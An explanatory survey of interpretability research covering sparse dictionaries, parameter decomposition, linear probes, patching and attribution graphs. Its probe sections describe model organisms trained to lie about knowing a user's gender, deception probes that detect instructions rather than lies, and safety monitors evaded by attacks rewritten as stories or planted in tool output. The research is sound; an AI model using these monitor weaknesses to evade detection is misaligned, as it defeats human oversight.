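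The team trained its probes on 4,046 prompts, using activations from Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model. The harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets. To make them harder to tell apart, the team added jailbreaks to some harmful prompts and turned others into innocent requests, such as asking how many words the text contained. The hardest test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and innocent requests that were not in the training data. The team scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

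The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. Probes on a single latent could not fit the training set. Probes on about 20 latents fit it and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but they were distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the dictionaries further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. Part of the problem was that the original dictionary's reconstruction of the activations lost information. A linear probe trained on that reconstruction had an AUC 0.002 lower on familiar test prompts, and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones, than a probe trained on the real activations.

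Smith and colleagues could not say exactly why the latents did worse. The dictionaries may have failed to learn the right concepts, or "harmful intent", as labelled in the datasets, may not be a simple combination of the model's concepts. In the second case, a dictionary could describe the model accurately and still be a poor tool for this job. The results contributed to the team's decision to work less on dictionaries.

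A single task might be a bad fit for the method, so Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, made the comparison on 113 yes-or-no tasks, from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence implies another. They tested whether adding probes on latents as an option alongside five standard kinds of classifier would improve performance. For each task they picked the method that did best on validation data, then scored it on separate test data, so that no method was picked for a lucky test score. With plenty of balanced data, they picked the latent probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance was slightly lower than with the five standard classifiers alone.

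They then made the tasks harder in ways that should favour meaningful latents, by cutting the training set to as few as two examples, making one of the answers rare, or flipping up to half of the labels. Latents brought no meaningful average gain in any of these settings. On eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data, latent probes often did worse than a plain linear one. One of these tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". A latent for living rooms had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 once the researchers translated the prompts, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all.

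This contradicted an earlier report from Anthropic that latent probes had a slight advantage. A weak baseline may partly explain the difference. When latent probes and baselines both used only the last token of a text, the latent probes did better on 2.2 percent of datasets. Letting the latent probes use every token raised their share to 19.6 percent, but it fell to 8.7 percent once the baselines could use every token too. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes this as a pattern in which promising results for dictionaries kept disappearing when the team tried hard to find a strong alternative. Newer autoencoders are better at reconstruction, but across eight designs Kantamneni and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement in probing.

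### Finding what nobody was looking for

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objects that these experiments do not test how well a dictionary decomposes a model. Even a perfect dictionary might not produce better classifiers, because a rule based on a few concepts won't necessarily generalise better than one based on many. This objection seems right but incomplete. Someone with clean labelled examples of a concept can look for its direction directly, and going through a dictionary can only lose information. But a dictionary with the right concepts should at least have come close on harmful intent, and the gap suggests that some concepts were missing or badly captured.

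Dictionaries have been more useful for finding things researchers had not thought to look for. While preparing their data, Smith and colleagues listed the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts, and found that one of the top ones responded to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, while the harmful prompts were all instructions. A probe could have scored well just by detecting questions, and the team is not sure it would have noticed this using linear probes alone. The team removed such differences before running its tests, which helped the linear probes too, so the comparison somewhat understates what the dictionary contributed.

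Kantamneni and colleagues had a similar experience with a well-known dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent seemed to respond to bad grammar but often didn't match the labels, and many of those labels looked wrong when the researchers checked them. They asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority vote differed from the label for 25 percent of them. They later discovered that an ordinary probe could find the same errors, but the single latent was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences.

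### Taking apart the weights

A dictionary describes what a network represents at some point in its computation, but not how the weights produce it. Parameter decomposition splits up the weights themselves. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) sets out what the components should be like: they must add up to the original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible on any one input, and each should be as simple as possible. For a table of weights W, a simple component consists of two directions:

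W ≈ Σ_c u_c · v_cᵀ

Component c takes the dot product of the incoming activation with v_c and outputs u_c scaled by the result. The method can use more components than W has rows or columns, so it can handle superposition.

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes how the approach developed. The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, split a network into components that each spanned all of its weights, and on each input kept only those with the highest estimated effect. Each component was as large as the network, so the method used a lot of memory. The stochastic version uses the simple components above and trains a helper model to predict which ones an input needs. To check the predictions, it scales down by random amounts the components predicted to be unneeded and measures how much the output changes.

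Bushnaq and colleagues added an adversary that searches for the combination of removals that does the most damage. They test combinations because two components can cancel each other out. Removing both would change nothing, but removing one would expose the effect of the other, so the method has to count both as needed. Testing combinations also discourages the method from splitting one mechanism into many narrow variants for different inputs, because the adversary could leave several of them on at once and make the output too large.

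They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The method could use up to 38,912 components but used only about 10,000, and an average token needed 205. When they varied the limit from half to four times its original size, the number of components in regular use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. With transcoders, a related kind of dictionary that imitates a layer's computation, the number in use grew roughly in proportion to the limit. The method also works on attention layers, which have been difficult to analyze with dictionaries. Several heads in one layer attend to recent tokens, and the team could stop all of them from doing so by removing the interaction between a single pair of components.

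The decomposition is far from exact. With only the components that the method marks as needed, the model predicts text about as well as it did after 8 to 12 percent of its training. This is similar to the GPT-4 result for a single layer, even though this method replaces nearly the whole model. However, the measure may not be comparable between such different models. The adversary also succeeds if it searches for long enough, as the output stays fairly close to the original after 20 steps but is nothing like it after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would be undesirable, but they do not claim to have reached the right amount.

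In a post announcing the work, the team calls the approach "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, give some reason to doubt this. They tried the approach on one weight matrix in Gemma-2-2B, then asked a language model judge to pick the odd one out from four text examples that activated one component and one example from a different component. The judge was right 20 percent of the time, no better than guessing. It was right 62 percent of the time for components found by their own method, which ties each weight component to a latent in a dictionary of activations. Their method trains the components to reproduce the matrix's own output, so the training signal doesn't have to pass through all the later layers.

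Cao and colleagues' result covers one matrix in each of three models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, so it does not show that a whole model of that size can be decomposed. They also left out the removal tests, which had mixed or negative effects in their experiments. Those tests discourage splitting, so the new method may bring back a problem that parameter decomposition had avoided.

### Training networks that come apart more easily

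Another option is to train a network whose parts are separate from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this with small models trained on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving only about 1 weight in 1,000 nonzero in their sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many neurons.

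The team wrote 20 simple tasks and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one with every other part of the model frozen at its average value. Circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model with the same overall performance. One task was to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. One neuron detects an opening quote, a second distinguishes single from double, and an attention head uses the first neuron to find the quote and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. The model could still do the task with everything outside the circuit frozen, and did badly when the team removed only the circuit.

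Researchers used their understanding of another circuit to predict a mistake. The model estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the average. As predicted, the model closed long nested lists with one bracket instead of two. Dense models of similar ability made the same error.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of comparable ability. At a given size, making the weights sparser simplifies the circuits but worsens the predictions. A larger model can improve both, but Gao and colleagues struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. On harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes. They do not expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models, and suggest using them to study dense ones.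 In a preliminary experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. When they changed how the sparse model represented the quote type and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the wrong quotation mark.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) describe a model by Drori that combines a sparse core with a dense output stage, which reduces the ability lost to sparsity. To study how much of a sparse model people can read, they tested single weights in several models. For each weight, they had a language model write a short program to predict where in a text the weight matters. They checked the program on new text by switching the weight off everywhere except at the predicted places and seeing whether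 the model still worked as before.

In the strictest test, 15 percent of the nonzero weights in a sparse model from Gao and colleagues had a description that held up, compared with 0.4 percent in an ordinary language model. Those two models were trained on different data, so a fairer comparison is between Drori's sparse model and a dense one with the same architecture and training text, where the figures were 9.6 and 1.5 percent. Sparse training helps, but most of the remaining weights still have no reliable description. The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it does.

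### Which aims need a list of parts?

"Enumerative safety" is the aim that depends most on decomposition. It would mean listing everything a model represents and checking that nothing dangerous is there, and Marks thinks many people were excited about dictionaries as a step towards it. The list would need to be nearly complete and reliably labelled, and no current method provides one for a large model. A missing latent for a London borough does no harm, but if the latent for a dangerous plan were missing, the list would look just like a safe model's.

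Discovery also requires dividing up the network without labels, but the division can be far less accurate. A researcher who finds a suspicious latent can check it by other means, as happened with the question marks, even if half of the other latents are meaningless. Monitoring a model for a concept that researchers can already label does not require a decomposition, and the evidence so far suggests that it usually works better without one.

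Marks is most interested in cases where researchers know what they want to remove but have no examples that isolate it. He and his colleagues worked on a classifier that guessed people's professions from short biographies and relied partly on gender. They identified the gender-related latents by hand and removed them, without any data that separated gender from profession. Deleting gendered words from the biographies later turned out to work well too, so the task was easier than it had seemed. Arguably, researchers could also often create the missing examples with the same effort. That would be harder in another case Marks describes, where researchers want to know whether a model gives the answer it believes or the answer it thinks the person believes.

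## When is it enough to know that a model holds a piece of information?

A probe is enough for a developer who wants to flag dangerous conversations, because the model's activations only need to differ reliably between dangerous and harmless conversations. A researcher who wants to explain or change an answer also needs to know whether the model uses the information, which a probe alone doesn't show.

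### How a probe works

To build a probe for cyberattacks, researchers run the model on a few thousand requests that experts have labelled as attacks or harmless. They save the activations h from one layer, either at a chosen token or averaged over the whole text. A linear probe turns h into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b)

The weights w are a direction. We add the constant b to the dot product of w and h, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1 (0 becomes 0.5, and 3 becomes about 0.95). Training leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts w and b to make p high for attacks and low for harmless requests, with the largest penalties for confident mistakes.

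Researchers then test the probe on held-out examples, which come from the same source as the training data but were not used in training. They should also test it on shifted data, which differ in language, length, topic or some other way. The probe can score misleadingly well on held-out examples because they share incidental patterns with the training data, such as the question marks that Smith and colleagues found only in their harmless prompts.

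A probe can succeed even when no single neuron is readable, because it adds up weak evidence from many neurons. Suppose each of 400 neurons is more active on French text by a fifth of the standard deviation of its random variation. A guess based on one neuron would be right about 54 percent of the time. If the variation is independent across neurons, adding all 400 multiplies the difference by 400 but the standard deviation by only 20, so a guess based on the sum would be right about 98 percent of the time. This only works if the evidence adds up along a fixed direction, as the linear representation hypothesis predicts.

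### Did the probe find the answer or learn it?

With enough training data, a powerful probe can learn a task that the model never represented. Hewitt and Liang checked for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), using ELMo, an early language model whose activations seemed to reveal each word's part of speech. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags and used the same tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can only learn this control task by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

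A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real parts of speech and 71.2 percent on the random tags. A probe with an extra layer of neurons scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity, which was 26 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the more powerful one. The more powerful probe's success is therefore weak evidence about ELMo. When they cut its extra layer from 1,000 neurons to 10, the probe's selectivity rose to 16.6 points with almost no loss on the real task.

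However, selectivity depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that did well on random tags even though other tests suggested that it was learning little by itself. The control task is based on the assumption that activations contain nothing that helps predict random tags, but they do identify the word, and some make its identity easier to read than others.

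Researchers still use control tasks, now often designed to test for a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether an activation from a model's written reasoning would produce the right answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could have done well by detecting position alone. The controls therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.28 AUC on a Llama model and 0.26 on a Qwen model, so they were detecting more than position.

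### Present but unused

Even a selective probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe detects. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses a property by deleting information about it and checking whether BERT could still predict words. They trained a linear probe for the property, removed the directions it relied on, and repeated this with new probes until a probe did no better than always guessing the most common label. For comparison, they also tested the effect of removing the same number of random directions.

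Across six linguistic properties, how accurately probes could read a property from BERT had no significant correlation with how much deleting it hurt BERT's word prediction. Probes could tell whether a word began a phrase 85 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for always guessing the more common answer, yet BERT's word prediction accuracy stayed at 94 percent after this information was deleted. Probes could identify broad parts of speech 92 percent of the time, and deleting that information cut word prediction accuracy from 94 to 62 percent, while random deletion cut it only to 90 percent. The deletions were at the end of the network, so BERT may have used phrase boundaries earlier.

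Later work found that this deletion method was imprecise. In two of the three cases tested in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), deleting random directions did more damage than the original method. This did not happen with the two newer methods, mean projection and LEACE. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) points to one cause of such problems. Even in a set-up designed to favour learning only the target concept, the trained probe gave some weight to other features, so deleting its direction would damage those too.

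The individual numbers from 2020 should therefore be treated with caution, but researchers have also found a gap between holding information and using it in newer models. In one experiment in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer identified the right answer to 74 percent of the questions that the model had just answered wrongly. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) reports that a probe on a small Llama model scored 0.93 at recognising rhetorical parallels, while the model itself scored 0.18 when asked. Part of that gap may come from the labelled examples used to train the probe.

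### Editing the board in Othello-GPT

Researchers can get better evidence that a model uses a piece of information by changing that information and checking whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Li and colleagues did this in *Emergent World Representations* (2022) with Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Although the model received only lists of moves, a non-linear probe could read the state of the board from its activations with high accuracy. When the team edited the activations to represent a different board state, the model's predicted moves changed accordingly.

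Linear probes had done poorly at reading the board state from a model trained on Othello moves, which seemed to be evidence against the idea that networks store concepts as directions. Nanda and colleagues found the reason in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). The earlier probes were trained to label discs as black or white, but the model represented them as "mine" or "yours". A direction for "mine" is positive for a black disc on Black's turn and negative on White's, so no fixed direction picks out black discs throughout a game. Linear probes worked with the new labels, and the team could control the model's moves by adding and subtracting directions. A failed probe is therefore poor evidence that the information is absent, because the researchers may have probed for the wrong concept.

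Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the test with seven language models and matched their features to the board without supervision, with up to 99 percent accuracy. The earlier result is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one network, although being able to read the board from a model's features is again not, on its own, evidence that the model uses it. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) proposes testing how a model adapts to new tasks instead. In Othello, different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. A model that has organised its knowledge around the board should treat those sequences alike when it learns a new task that depends only on the position.

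### Why monitors can do without an explanation

None of this matters much to someone who only wants an alarm, because a reliable correlation is enough for that. The probe also needs very little extra computation, since the model computes the activations anyway. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

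The correlation does have to hold on the conversations the monitor will be used on, and this has been a problem for probes meant to detect deception. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe on activations from identical factual statements that followed an instruction to be either honest or dishonest. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), at the UK's AI Security Institute, write in *Did you lie?* that Goldowsky-Dill's team reported catching at least 96 percent of deceptive answers at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code set the alarm threshold incorrectly, by pooling scores from individual tokens instead of using one average per answer. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2 percent.

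Cooney and colleagues also tested detectors on 13 model organisms, models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. One kind behaved as if the user were female, for example by choosing feminine word endings in French, but denied knowing the user's gender. The team checked the models' written reasoning to confirm that they believed the opposite of what they told the user. On these models, a probe like Goldowsky-Dill's had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.52, barely better than guessing, compared with 0.85 when the team prompted the original models to lie. The AUC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so part of the problem was again a badly placed threshold.

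Such probes fail partly because they learn to detect the instructions instead of the lie. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had models play characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The Goldowsky-Dill probe separated false from true answers with an AUC of 0.86 when only the false ones came with instructions to play a character, but its AUC fell to 0.44 when both did. In another test, the model had to give a sum in square brackets, and the researchers compared a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong one in square brackets. The probe's AUC was 0.17, meaning it usually rated the correct answer as more deceptive.

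von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe on examples that included instructions to answer wrongly, so that obedience no longer went along with truth. Its AUC was 0.98 on the role-play test where both answers had the same instructions. Better training data clearly help, but the team expects that there are other misleading patterns it has not found. It also counts a role-played falsehood as a lie if the model's usual assistant persona would contradict it, which is a reasonable choice for protecting users but a loose definition of deception.

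### One million conversations

Even a probe that works as intended will raise mostly false alarms if its target is rare. Suppose a service handles one million conversations, of which 100 are dangerous. A probe that catches 95 percent of the dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones will raise 95 real alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than 1 alarm in 100 is real. Blocking every flagged conversation would interrupt about 10,000 harmless conversations to stop 95 dangerous ones.

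The probe is still useful as a first filter, since it reduces a million conversations to about 10,000 that a slower classifier can check. If the classifier also catches 95 percent of dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones, about 90 dangerous and 100 harmless conversations remain. This assumes that the two make independent errors. In practice, the classifier is probably more likely to wrongly flag a harmless conversation if the probe did too.

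A high AUC does not guarantee a usable alarm, because it averages over all thresholds, including ones that would flag half of all traffic. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Xueping Gao (2026) tested whether probes on AI agents, models that act by using tools, could predict when the agents would obey malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. One probe had an AUC of 0.92, but at a threshold meant to allow 5 percent false alarms, it caught none of 38 bad cases, a sample slightly below Gao's preset minimum of 40. On two other benchmarks, monitors that combined activations with visible information caught 64 and 72 percent of bad cases at the same setting. Checking an agent repeatedly during a task also raises the chance of a false alarm. If each of ten independent checks has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, a harmless task has about a 40 percent chance of triggering at least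 one.

### Probes in deployed systems

Anthropic's system for Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses a probe as a first filter for requests and answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe was trained largely on synthetic conversations, and it smooths its score over neighbouring tokens so that one odd token does not trigger it. Exchanges that score high go to a separate classifier, and the system combines the two scores. When Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real traffic in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5 percent of exchanges to the classifier, and the complete system flagged 0.05 percent of all exchanges for refusal.

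The team also tested the probe alone on about 7,000 exchanges from people hired to get past the safeguards, with the threshold set to refuse 0.1 percent of ordinary chats. About 1.4 percent of these attacks succeeded. The probe nearly matched a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining the two worked better than using either alone, partly because their mistakes overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers.

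Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). They trained the probes on ordinary traffic, known attacks and harmless security questions that resemble attacks. When setting the threshold, they counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The training prompts were short, but the tests included prompts of around 900,000 tokens, with the attack hidden among large amounts of code.

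| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Attacks rewritten as stories missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, peak of a running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 14.2% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to judge the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

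The simplest probe failed on long prompts because it averages over all tokens, so a 100-token request in a 900,000-token prompt hardly affects the score. Taking the highest value of a running average solves this but gives harmless prompts many more chances to trigger an alarm. Kramár and colleagues preferred a probe that computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest result. It handles long prompts well but still misses over 40 percent of attacks rewritten as stories. Consulting Gemini 2.5 Flash only when the probe was unsure gave better results than using Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide. The team's findings informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini.

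Updates to the underlying model can also make a probe less reliable. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that harmless updates changed the false-alarm rate while barely changing the AUC. In the example of a million conversations, a rise from 1 to 3 percent would add 20,000 false alarms, even if the probe ranked conversations as well as before. Measuring AUC missed most of these failures, but estimating the false-alarm rate on trusted harmless prompts caught most of them. Probes may be fairly easy to repair after an update. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026), Duan realigned the updated model's activations with the old ones without using new labels, which repaired every probe that needed it in a targeted set of tests. The updates had evidently changed how the model represented the information without removing it.

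### Where probes are the wrong tool

Training a probe requires labelled examples, so an auditor who does not know what might be wrong with a model cannot train a probe to detect it. Even a large collection of probes covers only the problems that people had already thought of.

Probes also cannot explain how a model computed an answer. For the prompt "The capital of France is", a probe might read "France" from the last token's activations after the tenth layer but not before it. That would suggest when the information arrived, but not which attention heads moved it there or how later layers got from "France" to "Paris".

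## How can the steps from input to answer be traced?

Researchers who want to know how a model gets from "France" to "Paris" usually look for a circuit, the subset of parts and connections that carries out the task. Mechanisms can also be described in other ways. Barez and colleagues note that researchers in the 1990s described recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sentence one word at a time, as machines that switch between a limited set of states.

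A circuit is a set of causal claims, for example that one attention head brings in the country and a later layer uses it to find the capital. Showing that the model contains this information doesn't establish such claims, because a model can contain information without using it. BERT, for example, contained information about phrase boundaries that seemed unnecessary for predicting words. To test a circuit, researchers have to change something inside the model and see whether the answer changes as the claims imply.

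### Measuring the effect of one part

Activation patching takes three runs of the model. Suppose the clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the corrupted prompt is "The Colosseum is in". Researchers run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations. They then run it on the corrupted prompt, and finally run the corrupted prompt again with one activation replaced by the saved one. In each run they record the logit difference, which here is the model's raw score for "Paris" minus its raw score for "Rome". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, convert the three results into a single number:

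score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the clean run gives 3, the corrupted run −1 and the patched run 1, the score is (1 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5, so patching this one activation restores half of the difference. Researchers repeat the test for every head or layer to see which ones matter.

Researchers use raw scores rather than probabilities because the parts of a transformer add to raw scores directly. As Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, adding 2 to a token's raw score can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. But the logit difference can rise even when a patch restores nothing about Paris. In the example, a patch that broke the model so that it favoured neither city would move the difference from −1 to 0, giving a score of 0.25. Researchers can catch this by looking at the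 two raw scores separately.

Patching clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether a part is sufficient to restore the answer, while patching corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that detects both words promotes "Prize". If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, restoring only the head does nothing because "Peace" is still missing, so patching in clean activations finds only the neuron. The reverse test finds both parts, because corrupting either one in the clean run breaks the answer. The results are reversed if a model has two heads that can each do a job alone, because restoring either head brings the answer back but corrupting only one changes nothing.

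The results also depend on how researchers corrupt the prompt. Some replace the landmark with another, and others add random noise to the numbers that represent it. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on factual questions in GPT-2 XL. When they added noise, the MLPs around layer 16 stood out clearly as the place where the model recalled facts, but they stood out much less when the landmarks were swapped. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states it never reaches in normal use, so that its parts no longer function as usual, and they recommend swapping.

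### A circuit for choosing the right name

The best-known circuit in a language model comes from GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how it completes sentences with two names. One example first mentions that Mary and John went to a store, and then breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", and the model ranks the right name above the other one in 99.3 percent of such sentences. The team worked backwards from the output using path patching, which changes only what one part sends to another and so separates direct effects from indirect ones. They found a circuit of 26 heads, which does three main things:

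1. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has appeared before and record where.
2. Other heads carry this information to the last token, where it makes the next group of heads pay less attention to "John".
3. "Name mover" heads therefore attend mostly to "Mary", and copy that name to the output.

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging such a circuit, all based on F, the average logit difference between the two names. To measure F for the circuit alone, they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with that head's average output on similar sentences about three unrelated people. This removes the information about which name occurs twice but keeps the grammar.

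A circuit is faithful if it does the task about as well as the whole model. On the performance measure F, the model scored 3.56 and the circuit scored about 3.10, or 87 percent of the model's score.

A circuit is complete if it includes everything the model uses for the task. Suppose a model has two identical pathways, either of which is enough. A circuit with only one of them would be faithful but would leave out half of the mechanism. To detect this, researchers remove the same set of parts, K, from the circuit C and from the model M, and compare F(C without K) with F(M without K). If K is the pathway they found, the circuit stops working but the model still works. For the GPT-2 circuit, the two scores were close when K was a random set of heads or one whole group. But a search for the worst case found sets with gaps as large as 3.09, almost the circuit's entire score.

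A circuit is minimal if every part of it is needed. A backup can hide a part's contribution, so researchers first remove a suitable set of other parts, then check whether removing the part itself makes a difference. Every head in the circuit passed, but removing some of them changed F by only about 1 percent of the model's score.

Faithfulness was the weakest of these tests. A simpler circuit was about as faithful as the full one, even though it left out the heads that make the right answer less likely and those that copy the name only when the name movers are disabled. But it did worse than the full circuit when the team removed random sets of heads.

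The circuit led to a correct prediction. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted the sentence "Mary had a good day", the model wrongly preferred "John" 23 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. They acknowledge that someone could have found this weakness without the circuit.

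The circuit also has known gaps. It covers only attention heads, but the model cannot do the task if researchers remove all the MLPs after the first layer. The team could only speculate that the heads that push against the right answer keep the model from being overconfident. Zhang and Nanda later tried to recover the circuit by patching one head at a time. They detected at most one of the three name movers, whether they measured probability or logit difference, so much of the original result depended on path patching and manual inspection. F is an average, so it does not explain individual failures. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) examines those failures, after measuring an accuracy of 79.7 percent. This is well below the earlier figure of 99.3 percent, but that figure only requires the model to rank one name above the other.

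This circuit has become a standard test case, so an AI system that appears to discover it may only be repeating what it learned in training. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit's main groups of heads by referring to published work, which it credits to the wrong organisation.

### Attribution graphs

Finding the GPT-2 circuit took a lot of manual work, and its units were whole attention heads, which often do several unrelated jobs. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), which describes a method for tracing an answer through features instead of heads. For a given prompt and next token, the method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others on the way to the output.

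The method relies on transcoders. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a set of activations, whereas a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, using a small number of active features from a large dictionary. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that a feature is typically a combination of many neurons, each with its own non-linear function, so tracing it through an MLP becomes unmanageable. Replacing the MLP with a transcoder avoids this problem.

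Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones:

a_k = JumpReLU(W_enc,k · x_k)

ŷ_m = Σ_{k ≤ m} W_dec,k→m · a_k

Here x_k is the residual stream at layer k and a_k lists how active each of that layer's features is. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. The prediction for the MLP output at layer m, ŷ_m, is the sum of what the features from layer m and all earlier layers write to it. Letting features write to later layers keeps the graphs short. On one prompt comparing Copenhagen with Zagreb, ordinary transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next, which the cross-layer version merged into features in the first layer. But if the real model does strengthen the concept step by step, the graph won't show it.

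The replacement is imperfect. In a small 18-layer model, the version with transcoders chose the same next token as the original for 50 percent of predictions in a test that excluded the easiest ones. To study a particular prompt, the team therefore adds error nodes, which contain whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce, and fixes each head's attention pattern (how much it draws on each position) at the values from the original run. The replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but it may reach it by different steps.

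The fixed attention patterns also make it easy to calculate one feature's influence on another. This influence is the first feature's activation times the weight connecting them. If a Texas feature has an activation of 4 and its connection to a "say Austin" feature has a weight of 0.5, it contributes 2. The contributions to a feature add up to its total input before the threshold is applied.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. The team prunes the graph by keeping only the features and connections that most influence the output. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20 percent. The pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes, so researchers group related features by hand.

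The researchers then tested the graph by changing features in the original model. Across many pairs of features, the influence calculated from the graph had a correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the earlier feature. The same change had fairly similar effects in the replacement and original models one layer later, but the effects diverged more with each further layer. The graph is therefore more reliable for single steps than for long chains.

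### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, using 30 million transcoder features. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin from similar sentences.

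In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Separately, features for the word "capital" activate features that promote the name of a capital. Both lead to features that promote "Austin". The graph also connects Dallas directly to Austin, so the model seems to use both two-step reasoning and a shortcut.

The team tested this by suppressing one group of features at a time. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model answered with the capitals of other states. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the features for naming a capital and left the Texas features largely unchanged. When the team directly suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave answers that were not capitals.

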